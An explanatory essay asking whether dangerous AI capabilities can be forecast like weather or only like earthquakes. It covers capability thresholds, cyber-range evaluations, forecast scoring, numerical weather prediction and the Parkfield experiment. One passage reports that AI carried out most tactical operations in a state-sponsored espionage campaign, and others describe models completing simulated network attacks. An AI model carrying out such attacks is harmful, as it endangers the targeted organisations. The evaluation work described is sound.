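# Is the onset of dangerous AI capabilities more like weather or like earthquakes?

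## What would it mean to forecast a dangerous AI capability?

Weather forecasting has had more success than earthquake prediction. In 1972, the US weather service's three-day forecasts of the daily high temperature were off by an average of six degrees. By 2012 the average error was three degrees, according to figures from the statistician Nate Silver quoted in StatsChat's *Weather forecasting* (2012). Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes strike a region over the long run. But no one can reliably predict an earthquake, which in seismology means naming its time, place and size narrowly enough to act on. A famous prediction for Parkfield, California, was off by more than a decade.

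In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a book about why some predictions succeed and most fail, Silver compares weather forecasting with earthquake prediction. Part of his explanation, according to getAbstract's summary, is that scientists understand the forces behind the weather but not what goes on underground. Weather was not always easy to forecast, though. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Silver writes that a thunderstorm might have stayed "roughly as unpredictable as an earthquake" if meteorologists had given up on modelling the atmosphere.

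Each generation of AI systems can do things the last one could not, and some of those things could cause serious harm. Because safeguards take time to build, developers and governments would like to know in advance when a dangerous capability will arrive. Four features of weather forecasting bear on whether they can. Meteorologists have precursors, which are measurable signs that precede an event and give some indication of when it will come. They run ensembles, which are many forecasts from slightly different starting points or models, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. They have enormous volumes of data. They also get fast feedback, since they can check a forecast of rain for tomorrow within a day or so.

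### Training and testing a language model

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, which its developer sets by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the values so that the model gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

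Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this prediction task, and lower is better. The usual formula scores each token as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.1. Developers measure loss on text kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on one fixed set of held-out data drawn from the company's own code. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes. Regulators use it as a rough proxy for ability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose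 training took more than 10^25 operations.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for, say, solving science problems or writing working code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss is a good predictor of a model's strength straight after pretraining but does not depend on this second stage. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Even a perfect forecast of o3's loss would therefore not have been enough to predict its abilities.

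To find out what a finished model can do, evaluators give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A cyber range is a demanding kind of benchmark in which the model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. "The Last Ones", a range used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The score depends on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, extra training and amount of computing power that evaluators use to bring out what the model can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

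### Who draws the line

A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which serious harm becomes much easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI), and the other leading companies track nearly the same ones.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's upper threshold for cybersecurity, called Critical. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

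A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for this, which compares novices' success rates at simulating a core sequence of steps with and without the model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

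People choose these thresholds, and no single set has won general acceptance. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports this after comparing the published ones. Some companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on how much extra harm is expected. The start-up Magic uses a reduction of at least tenfold in an expert attacker's costs.

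Whether a model crosses a company's threshold depends on the company's policy as well as the model's capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) gives an example. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the cyber evaluation The Last Ones in 2 of 10 trials. OpenAI classed the model as High, the level below Critical, and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the evaluation in 6 of 10 trials, but this triggered no threshold procedure because Anthropic's policy at the time had no cyber threshold. If someone had asked in March whether Anthropic would cross its cyber threshold that spring, the right answer would have been no, however capable the model turned out to be.

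Anterola and colleagues try to compare the companies' thresholds on a common scale. For cyber attacks, they estimate expected yearly harm as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the damage per success. In their example of ransomware against large firms, they assume that a model like Mythos Preview, open to the public, adds 5,000 attempts a year. With a success rate of 0.60 and $4 million in damage per success, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The 0.60 is the model's score on the cyber range. Multiplying the success rates for the separate stages of an attack gives 0.084 for what they treat as the same quantity, which reduces the estimate to about $1.7 billion. They flag this sevenfold gap as an open question.

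Other inputs are no more certain. The calculation scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the remaining numbers are the researchers' own assumptions. They find that, across that interval, public access to such a model adds well over $1 billion of expected yearly harm, before counting anything AI does for defenders. But their calculation gives nearly $50 billion even for an AI that never completes the range, mostly from phishing and other common fraud, so the harm estimate doesn't show where on the scale of ability to draw the line. Anterola and colleagues instead base their proposed line on a simpler criterion, the change from no completions of The Last Ones to some, with the budget fixed at 100 million tokens.

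Even that threshold is imprecise, because two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The proposal tries to guard against a lucky run by requiring the lower end of this interval to exceed zero, but with the interval it uses, a single success already meets that condition. Bad luck matters too, since a model that truly succeeds one time in twenty will fail all ten trials about 60% of the time.

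In biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a numerical floor. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no outcomes to check estimates against, and no existing test is at once unsaturated, widely validated and complete from planning to release. Anthropic had set a threshold in advance at a doubling of experts' performance. Its trials measured 1.82 times for one model and 1.97 for a later one, both without confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the second model reached the threshold.

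For AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in 134 days on a composite of benchmarks. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16. This rate is below their threshold but above Anthropic's own, which is a doubling of the rate of progress, measured over a whole year.

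### Three dates for one onset

The onset of a capability is when it first crosses its threshold, which can mean any of three dates. The first is when the model has the ability, meaning that some feasible set of prompts, tools and budget would bring it out, whether or not anyone has tried. The second is when a test shows it. The third is when someone can use it in the world, which also depends on who has access, what safeguards are in place and what it costs to run.

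A model can have an ability long before a test shows it. AISI measures the time horizon of models on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate (here 80%). Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. At the smaller budget AISI had found horizons doubling every 4.7 months, and at that pace the climb from 2 hours to 14 takes about 13 months. An evaluator who kept to the small budget could thus report an ability a year after it was there to find. (Disputes over whether some abilities are "emergent", absent in small models and present in large ones, turn partly on measurement too.)

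Policy often determines the gap between onset in a test and onset in use. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and it planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first. It released Astra publicly on 3 September, the date of its *Safety overview* (2026). Onset in the model therefore came before the August tests. Onset in a test came on 7 August or 1 September, depending on how much evidence one requires. If the safeguards hold, onset in use comes later still for an attacker without privileged access.

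Harmful use can also come before an AI can carry out a full attack unaided. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, as Jackson and colleagues recount. Anthropic's best model that month, Claude Opus 4.5, failed all 15 of its attempts at The Last Ones, completing an average of 11 of the 32 steps. The first full completions came in April 2026. People had done the work the AI could not do, so a forecast aimed only at fully unaided attacks would have missed a serious harm by five months.

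Outsiders may struggle to date the onset of automated AI research at all. The independent evaluator METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by those who saw it.

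### What makes a forecast good

A forecast here is a statement, made in advance, of how probable an outcome is over a stated period. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, when the US weather service gives a 20% chance of rain, it is well calibrated if rain falls on about one in five such days.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. OpenAI warned of approaching biological risk in June 2025 and released a model it rated High in July, a lead time of about one month. In December it said that its coming models might reach High in cybersecurity (Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025)), and it released the first model it treated as High in that area in February 2026, a lead time of about two months.

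Neither warning came with a probability, and the December one was hard to get wrong, because OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. A forecaster who warns about every model will never miss an onset, but their false-alarm rate, the share of cases without an event in which they gave a warning, will be 100%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens in 10 cases out of 100, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling the cases apart.

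Suppose a second forecaster says 40% in 25 of the cases and 0% in the other 75, and all ten events fall among the 25. The score is (10 × 0.6² + 15 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.06. Skill is the improvement over always forecasting the base rate, so this forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.06/0.09, or one third. If the 40% forecasts count as warnings, the forecaster missed no events and gave 15 false alarms in the 90 cases without an event, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how much disruption each warning causes, since evacuating a city is more disruptive than delaying a product launch.

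To score AI forecasts in this way, someone has to write questions that a later observer can settle. One example is "Before 1 July 2026 some model will complete The Last Ones in at least 2 of 10 trials, at 100 million tokens a trial." Unlike "AI will soon be able to hack companies," it specifies what counts as onset, the budget and the date, and the April results would have settled it. Someone who had given it 40% in January would have scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. However, one question is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and a threshold can be crossed for the first time only once.

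## Why did weather become forecastable?

Weather services have no shortage of cases, since they issue forecasts for the whole globe every day.

Weather forecasting took most of a century to reach this point. In the early 1900s the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate future weather from present weather. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) calls the idea audacious, because there were no computers, few routine observations and little evidence that weather was predictable. A team in Princeton ran the first computer forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened, and a team in Stockholm made the first real-time ones in 1954. Computers could not handle the full equations until the 1970s.

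### The forecasting cycle

A forecast starts with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies global forecasts to national weather services, receives around 800 million a day. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that about 60 million are available for use after quality control. Most come from satellites, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

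Even these observations leave gaps. In 2013, ECMWF had 11 to 13 million observations for each twice-daily update of a model atmosphere with 80 million variables (Isaksen 2013). Forecasters fill the gaps through data assimilation, which uses the forecast made a few hours earlier as a first guess at the current weather. A computer compares this guess with observations from a window of several hours and looks for the starting state that best fits both, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The state must also evolve over the window according to the laws of physics. The result is called the analysis. In 2013, data assimilation took as much computing power as the ten-day forecast that followed.

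ECMWF adopted the current form of data assimilation in 1997. For years its forecasts had been worse for the Southern Hemisphere than for the Northern. This gap closed after 1999, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to better use of satellite data.

Next, the model carries the analysis forward in time. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models, and applies the equations for fluid motion, mass, heat and gas pressure to each box in steps of a few minutes. It treats the air inside a box as uniform, so it can't represent a small cloud or a gust. Modellers add formulas that approximate their average effect.

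Forecasters then compare the actual weather with what they predicted. The comparison helps them correct the starting state for the next forecast. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, runs its UK model 24 times a day (Met Office, 2025).

Bauer and colleagues consider this constant checking a fundamental advantage over many other sciences, because it lets researchers find out where an error came from. In February 2014, a six-day forecast put a weather pattern over Europe in the wrong place. Researchers traced the error to a likely source in the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations are sparse. They reran the forecast while keeping that region close to what had happened, and the error over Europe fell by about half. ECMWF also tests each type of observation by making forecasts with and without it.

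Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved slowly, by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They credit better science, better use of observations and faster computers, but find it hard to separate these contributions because a better model makes more of the observations usable.

Whether the pace has held since then depends on the measure. One of ECMWF's long-running scores is how many days ahead a single forecast stays above a fixed standard of accuracy. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear recent improvement in this score, partly because some years are easier to forecast than others, which hides small gains. But after an upgrade in November 2024, ECMWF's ensemble forecasts for five days ahead reached their highest skill so far. The share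 of its ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors has fallen from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

### How fast errors grow

No estimate of the atmosphere's current state is perfect, and small errors in it grow as the forecast runs forward. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, showed in 1963 that even in a system of three simple equations, two runs from almost identical starting points can end up completely different.

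While an error is small, it grows roughly like compound interest:

error(t) = error(0) × 2^(t/τ)

Here error(0) is the error in the starting state, t is the time since the start, and τ is the time the error takes to double. Researchers estimate τ by running a model twice from slightly different starting states and measuring how quickly the runs diverge. The first estimates came from very simple models, as Lorenz (1975) recounts.

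Suppose the error doubles every τ = 1.5 days and a forecast is useful until its error reaches a fixed limit, 16 times the initial error. Since 16 is 2^4, that takes four doublings, and the forecast lasts 4 × 1.5 = 6 days. If better observations halve the initial error, reaching the limit takes five doublings, and the forecast lasts 7.5 days. Each further halving adds another 1.5 days, so forecasters have to keep doubling their precision to extend the forecast by equal amounts.

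A τ of 1.5 days is close to what modern estimates imply. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* puts the current useful range at around 10 days and estimates that a tenfold cut in initial uncertainty would add up to five more. The formula gives almost the same answer, 1.5 × log₂(10) ≈ 5.0 days. If better starting states had been the only source of progress, forecasters would have had to cut the initial error by about 37% every decade to gain one extra day per decade.

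Meteorologists could estimate in advance how much forecasts could improve. Lorenz (1982) concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as seven-day forecasts were at the time. At a gain of one day of lead time per decade, that improvement takes about 30 years.

The formula only works for small errors. Errors grow more slowly as they get larger, and they stop growing when the forecast is no more accurate than the weather of a random day from the same season.

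### The two-week limit

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the formula does not hold for arbitrarily small errors in the atmosphere. If it did, every ten halvings of the initial error would add 15 days, and forecasters could see as far ahead as they liked. In his account, τ depends on the size of the thing being forecast. Errors in the position of a large low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and those in the small eddies inside the clouds faster still. These small errors then spread to larger scales. As forecasters eliminate the larger errors, the ones that remain are those that grow fastest.

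Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with round numbers. Imagine perfect observations and a model that is good for seven days, whose only flaw is that it treats each box of air as uniform. Now halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors are in smaller features, and in Palmer's example they double twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the one after that less than a day. The total is

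(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days

however small the boxes become. In the 1963 equations, by contrast, a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length.

The two-week limit on forecasts is an average for day-to-day weather, and other phenomena have different limits. Lorenz's 1969 calculation put the limit at about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) explains that averages over large areas and long periods are easier to predict than the weather at one place and time. Forecasters can predict El Niño, a swing in tropical sea temperature, three to four months ahead, according to Bauer and colleagues.

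The argument for a finite limit is strong, but when Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the limit followed rigorously from the equations of fluid motion.

### From one forecast to fifty

Some days are much easier to forecast than others. To find out which, meteorologists run an ensemble, typically of about 50 forecasts. They start each one from a slightly different version of the analysis, within its known uncertainty. They can produce these versions by repeating the data assimilation with the observations altered by amounts consistent with measurement error. ECMWF also varies the approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes from run to run, because the model is uncertain too.

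The weather is predictable on days when the 50 forecasts stay close together and unpredictable when they scatter. Forecasters can also get a probability by counting the forecasts. If 15 of the 50 show rain in London on Thursday, the chance of rain is 30%. Weather services often refine this number by including nearby places or correcting for known biases.

Forecasters check whether these probabilities are calibrated by counting how often it rained when they forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for other values. They also check the ensemble's spread, since the typical distance between members should match the typical error of their average. Haiden and colleagues found a very good match for the large-scale flow about 5 km up. For temperature lower in the atmosphere, they found that the members were too close together, making the ensemble overconfident, and that this problem had worsened.

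Checks like these lead to quick corrections. The November 2024 upgrade increased the spread of ECMWF's forecasts near the ground, which improved its wind forecasts. Staff then noticed that some individual forecasts in the ensemble were rather extreme, and they expected to reduce the spread somewhat in a later version.

Probabilistic forecasts let people act before they are certain. Palmer writes that relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food, water and medicine, because single forecasts were too unreliable. Some now choose a threshold probability in advance, based on costs and benefits, and send supplies when the ensemble's probability exceeds it.

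### Forecasts learned from the archive

Until recently, every leading forecast model calculated the weather from physical equations. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a Google DeepMind model that instead learned from a reanalysis, an archive of past weather that ECMWF built by applying data assimilation to decades of observations. The model beat the most accurate conventional single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

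ECMWF began running its own machine-learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based model. For rain, this adds half a day to a day of lead time. For the large-scale flow, Haiden and colleagues estimate that machine-learned models are about a third of a day ahead, or roughly three years of progress at the old pace. ECMWF introduced a second version of the ensemble in May 2026.

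With a large enough archive of past cases, these models can forecast without explicit equations, which is encouraging for fields that lack a good theory. But the archive itself depends on theory, because ECMWF used a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. AIFS also needs a starting state from data assimilation for each new forecast (Dance, 2025).

A model that learns from an archive can become less accurate when conditions change. After AIFS went into operation, it began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which its developers nicknamed "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) traced the problem partly to an update of the physics-based model, which had changed the soil-moisture values in the starting states. Presumably the new values differed too much from those in the training data. Haiden and colleagues found that the lead of machine-learned models tends to shrink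 over time unless developers retrain them on recent data.

The archive also contains no forecasts with almost perfect starting states. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors 1,000 times smaller than usual. Small-scale errors then grew very rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model from Huawei.

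*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states of twice-daily GraphCast forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the actual weather as closely as possible. Errors at ten days fell by an average of 86%, and the forecasts had some skill beyond 30 days.

Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find these starting states, and they leave open whether anyone could find them in real time. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, on day four. In a follow-up study, they left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount (*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning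 Weather Models*, 2026). So the large improvement in the first experiment doesn't show that the adjusted starting states were closer to the real state of the atmosphere. And if small errors fail to grow in GraphCast, as they fail to grow in Pangu-Weather, a 30-day GraphCast forecast is little evidence about the limit in the real atmosphere. For practical purposes, that limit is still two weeks.

### What forecasters still get wrong

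Nobody can reliably predict a tornado in Texas a week in advance, as Palmer notes. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for small-scale events at between hours and days. Better data won't help much, since cutting initial uncertainty tenfold would add five days to forecasts of ordinary weather but much less to forecasts of thunderstorms. Predicting the exact place and time of a tornado is more like predicting an earthquake than forecasting tomorrow's temperature.

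Forecasts for three to four weeks ahead are still poor. ECMWF's seasonal forecast for the winter of 2024–25 had some skill over the Northern Hemisphere, but it missed the unusual cold in North America.

Machine-learned models have trouble predicting the strength of storms. AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model, but it tends to underestimate the storms' strength. Magnusson reports that, two days before Storm Éowyn in January 2025, AIFS placed the strongest wind more accurately but gave its speed as 33 metres per second rather than 46. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS also has a coarser resolution, 31 km against 9 km, so the physics-based model remains indispensable for fine detail.

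Record-breaking heat is hard to forecast for a different reason, since it exceeds anything a place has experienced before. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of records in 2022, counting as a record any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and time of day. Between 39% and 45% of these records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and records occurred about one and a half times as often as that ensemble's probabilities implied. Two machine-learned ensembles did much better. Depending on lead time, 9–17% of records were hotter than every member of one and 11–21% were hotter than every member of the other, and records occurred almost as often as these ensembles forecast.

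Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found instead that machine-learned models underestimate record heat more than physics-based ones do. Wessel and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair because it used single forecasts. A model trained to minimise its squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, it will forecast 35°C and miss the extreme. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes hit the extreme by chance. An ensemble can show both outcomes and their probabilities, so it is a better basis for comparison. But the new test covers only temperature in a single year, so machine-learned ensembles may not have the same advantage for record wind or rain.

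## Why has short-term earthquake prediction failed?

Seismologists know in outline why earthquakes happen. The plates of the Earth's crust move past each other by a few centimetres a year, but friction holds the two sides of a fault together, so stress builds up until the fault suddenly slips. To predict the slip, a seismologist would need to know how much stress the fault is under and how much it can withstand. Both vary from place to place along the fault, and nobody can measure them directly over a large area several kilometres underground. Seismologists infer them from movements and vibrations recorded mostly at the surface.

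Seismologists also have few cases to learn from. On one part of California's Calaveras fault, similar earthquakes seem to recur every 70 to 85 years. A stretch of the San Andreas fault that broke in 1857 has not had a great earthquake since. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, but testing a theory about such a fault could easily take longer than the rest of a seismologist's life.

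### Haicheng and Tangshan

In the early 1970s many seismologists thought they would soon be able to predict earthquakes. On 4 February 1975 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Haicheng in north-eastern China. More than a million people lived near the epicentre. Chinese seismologists announced that they had predicted the earthquake and that very few people had died.

*Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) disputes this account. An official Chinese publication from 1988 reported 1,328 deaths and 16,980 injuries. A swarm of small earthquakes had begun more than 24 hours before the main one, and residents could feel many of them, so some people may have left their homes without any official prediction. China was also still in the Cultural Revolution, and an American delegation reported that belief in earthquake prediction had become part of political orthodoxy,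 which gave officials a reason to exaggerate.

The death toll doesn't rule out a useful warning, since many more people might have died without one. But the clearest sign at Haicheng was the foreshocks, smaller earthquakes that sometimes come before a large one, and many large earthquakes have no foreshocks that people notice. In July 1976 an earthquake that nobody had predicted struck Tangshan, about 400 km from Haicheng, and killed at least 240,000 people.

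The US Geological Survey (USGS) doesn't count Haicheng as a success. According to USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?*, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake.

### The Parkfield experiment

Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California, looked like a good place to try short-term prediction. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.9 years apart. The last two were nearly identical. They started in the same place, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

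*The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) gives a physical explanation for the regularity. It assumes that plate movement loads the fault by 2.8 cm a year and that each earthquake releases about 60 cm of slip, so the fault needs 60/2.8 ≈ 21 years to build up the same strain again.

The 1934 earthquake came about a decade too early to fit the pattern. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a strong foreshock had triggered it. They left out the 1934 earthquake and fitted a straight line through the other five dates, which put the next earthquake at 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, with 95% confidence. In their model, an earthquake could come early but never late, because the fault had to fail once the stress reached a certain level. They therefore expected the next one before 1993.

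Leaving out the 1934 earthquake made the series look much more regular than it was. The actual intervals ranged from 12 to 32 years. Treating all five intervals as independent draws from a bell curve gives almost the same central date, but the 95% range runs from about 1966 to 2010.

Bakun and Lindh knew their sample was tiny, and wrote in a note that the confidence interval had very limited significance. The same note gives a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, from a separate analysis. If earthquakes struck Parkfield at random at the average rate, the chance would have been 31%. No earthquake came by then, so the 67% forecast has a Brier score of 0.45 and the 31% forecast a score of 0.10, where lower is better. One outcome isn't enough to show which method was better.

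While they waited, scientists filled the area with instruments. Lasers measured distances of 5 to 8 km across the fault several times a week, to within about 1 mm. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect changes in strain of about one part in a billion over a few hours. A computer located new earthquakes within minutes, and a paging system alerted the scientists on the project. They had some reason to hope for a warning. Twelve days before the 1966 earthquake, someone had noticed fresh cracks in the fault zone, and about nine hours before it, an irrigation pipeline that crossed the fault had broken.

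The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years after the predicted period ended. It had the expected magnitude, 6.0, and broke the expected stretch of the fault. But *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that none of the instruments monitoring water wells, strain, electric and magnetic fields, and seismic waves had picked up a statistically significant sign beforehand. There was no magnitude 5 foreshock either, unlike in 1934 and 1966.

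Simple theories of timing failed as well. In one, a fault slips as soon as it regains the strain it lost in the previous earthquake, but the fault at Parkfield had regained that strain long before 2004. In another, a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, and the 2004 earthquake was too small for that. Researchers have suggested that a nearby earthquake in 1983 relieved some of the stress, but this would explain a delay of only a few years.

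Getting the place and size right was also less impressive than it sounds. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (2006), Jackson and Kagan argue that the prediction was too vague to meet the accepted definition of an earthquake prediction, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance.

The Parkfield earthquake is strong evidence against the idea that seismologists had missed obvious precursors only because they had too few instruments in the right place. But it was a single magnitude 6 earthquake, so it can't show that larger ones also come without warning.

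### Is prediction impossible in principle?

By 1997, when the Parkfield earthquake was four years overdue, Geller and colleagues had concluded that prediction faced a more fundamental problem than a shortage of instruments. In their view, large earthquakes begin the same way as small ones. Small earthquakes start all the time, and each has some chance of growing into a large one, depending on fine details of the stress and strength of the rock throughout a large volume, not just near the starting point. A seismologist would have to know these details very accurately and would also need a quantitative theory to turn them into a prediction, but no such theory existed.

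The main evidence for the view that large earthquakes are small ones that kept going is the distribution of earthquake sizes. Except among the very largest, the number of earthquakes falls with magnitude in the same way at every scale, down to magnitude zero, as one would expect if the view were right. Physicists call such a system self-organised critical. A common illustration is a pile of sand to which someone adds one grain at a time. Most grains do nothing or start a small slide, but occasionally one starts a slide that carries away half the pile.

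The distribution of earthquake sizes fits this picture but doesn't prove it, because a fault could slip slowly for hours before a large rupture without changing how many earthquakes of each size occur. The 2004 Parkfield earthquake later provided more direct support. Harris and Arrowsmith report an estimate that it started in a zone probably less than 30 m across, in a process smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake, although the stretch of fault that breaks at Parkfield is 20 to 25 km long. If larger earthquakes start in the same way, even detecting the start might not reveal how big the earthquake would become.

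"Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted", by Geller and colleagues, reported a consensus at a 1996 meeting that individual earthquakes are "probably inherently unpredictable", but despite its title it did not claim to have proved that prediction is impossible. They argued that it makes no practical difference whether prediction is impossible or just extremely hard, because researchers have tried the obvious ideas for a century and each failure makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. Their case is less exact than Lorenz's case for a two-week limit on weather forecasts, because Lorenz could calculate how fast errors grow in a model of the atmosphere and seismologists had no comparable model of a fault.

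In *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?*, a reply published in October 1997, Wyss compared Geller and colleagues to the experts who advised against paying for Columbus's voyage. He expected researchers to find out in the long run how far at least some earthquakes can be predicted. A summary of the exchange, filed under Jackson and Kagan (1997), *Response*, includes another criticism of Geller and colleagues' article. This criticism urges researchers to keep studying what happens in faults before they rupture, to keep measuring the crust and to test prediction claims statistically.

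Part of the dispute is about what "prediction" means. In *Are Earthquakes Predictable?*, Kagan (1997) writes that the answer depends on the definition. Earthquakes could be partly predictable, as Wyss hopes, even if nobody will be able to name the time, place and size of most large ones.

### The search for precursors

Researchers have reported thousands of strange phenomena before earthquakes, including changes in groundwater, electrical signals and odd animal behaviour. They generally identified these as precursors only after the earthquake. Geller and colleagues describe how a group of prediction researchers invited nominations for the best cases and set basic standards, such as a precise definition of the anomaly, detection at more than one station and disclosure of negative results. None of the 31 nominations fully met the standards.

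In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, two geophysicists in France, tried a different approach. In laboratory experiments, a fault slips slowly and then faster before it ruptures. Real faults might do the same, but the movement could be too small to see in the data for any single earthquake. So they combined 3,026 GPS records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. At each five-minute step they calculated

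S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²

Here u(t) is how far a station had moved, g is the movement expected at that station from slip where the earthquake later began, and σ is the station's noise level. Random movements should mostly cancel out in the sum, while movements in the expected direction should add up.

S rose in roughly the two hours before the earthquakes. When Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation for 100,000 sets of random times, they found a similar rise in only 0.03% of the sets.

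Other scientists could check the result quickly because Bletery and Nocquet had published their data and code. GPS stations in the same region share some errors, so they can all appear to move together when the ground is still. When Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard removed this shared noise, the two-hour signal disappeared (Owen 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*).

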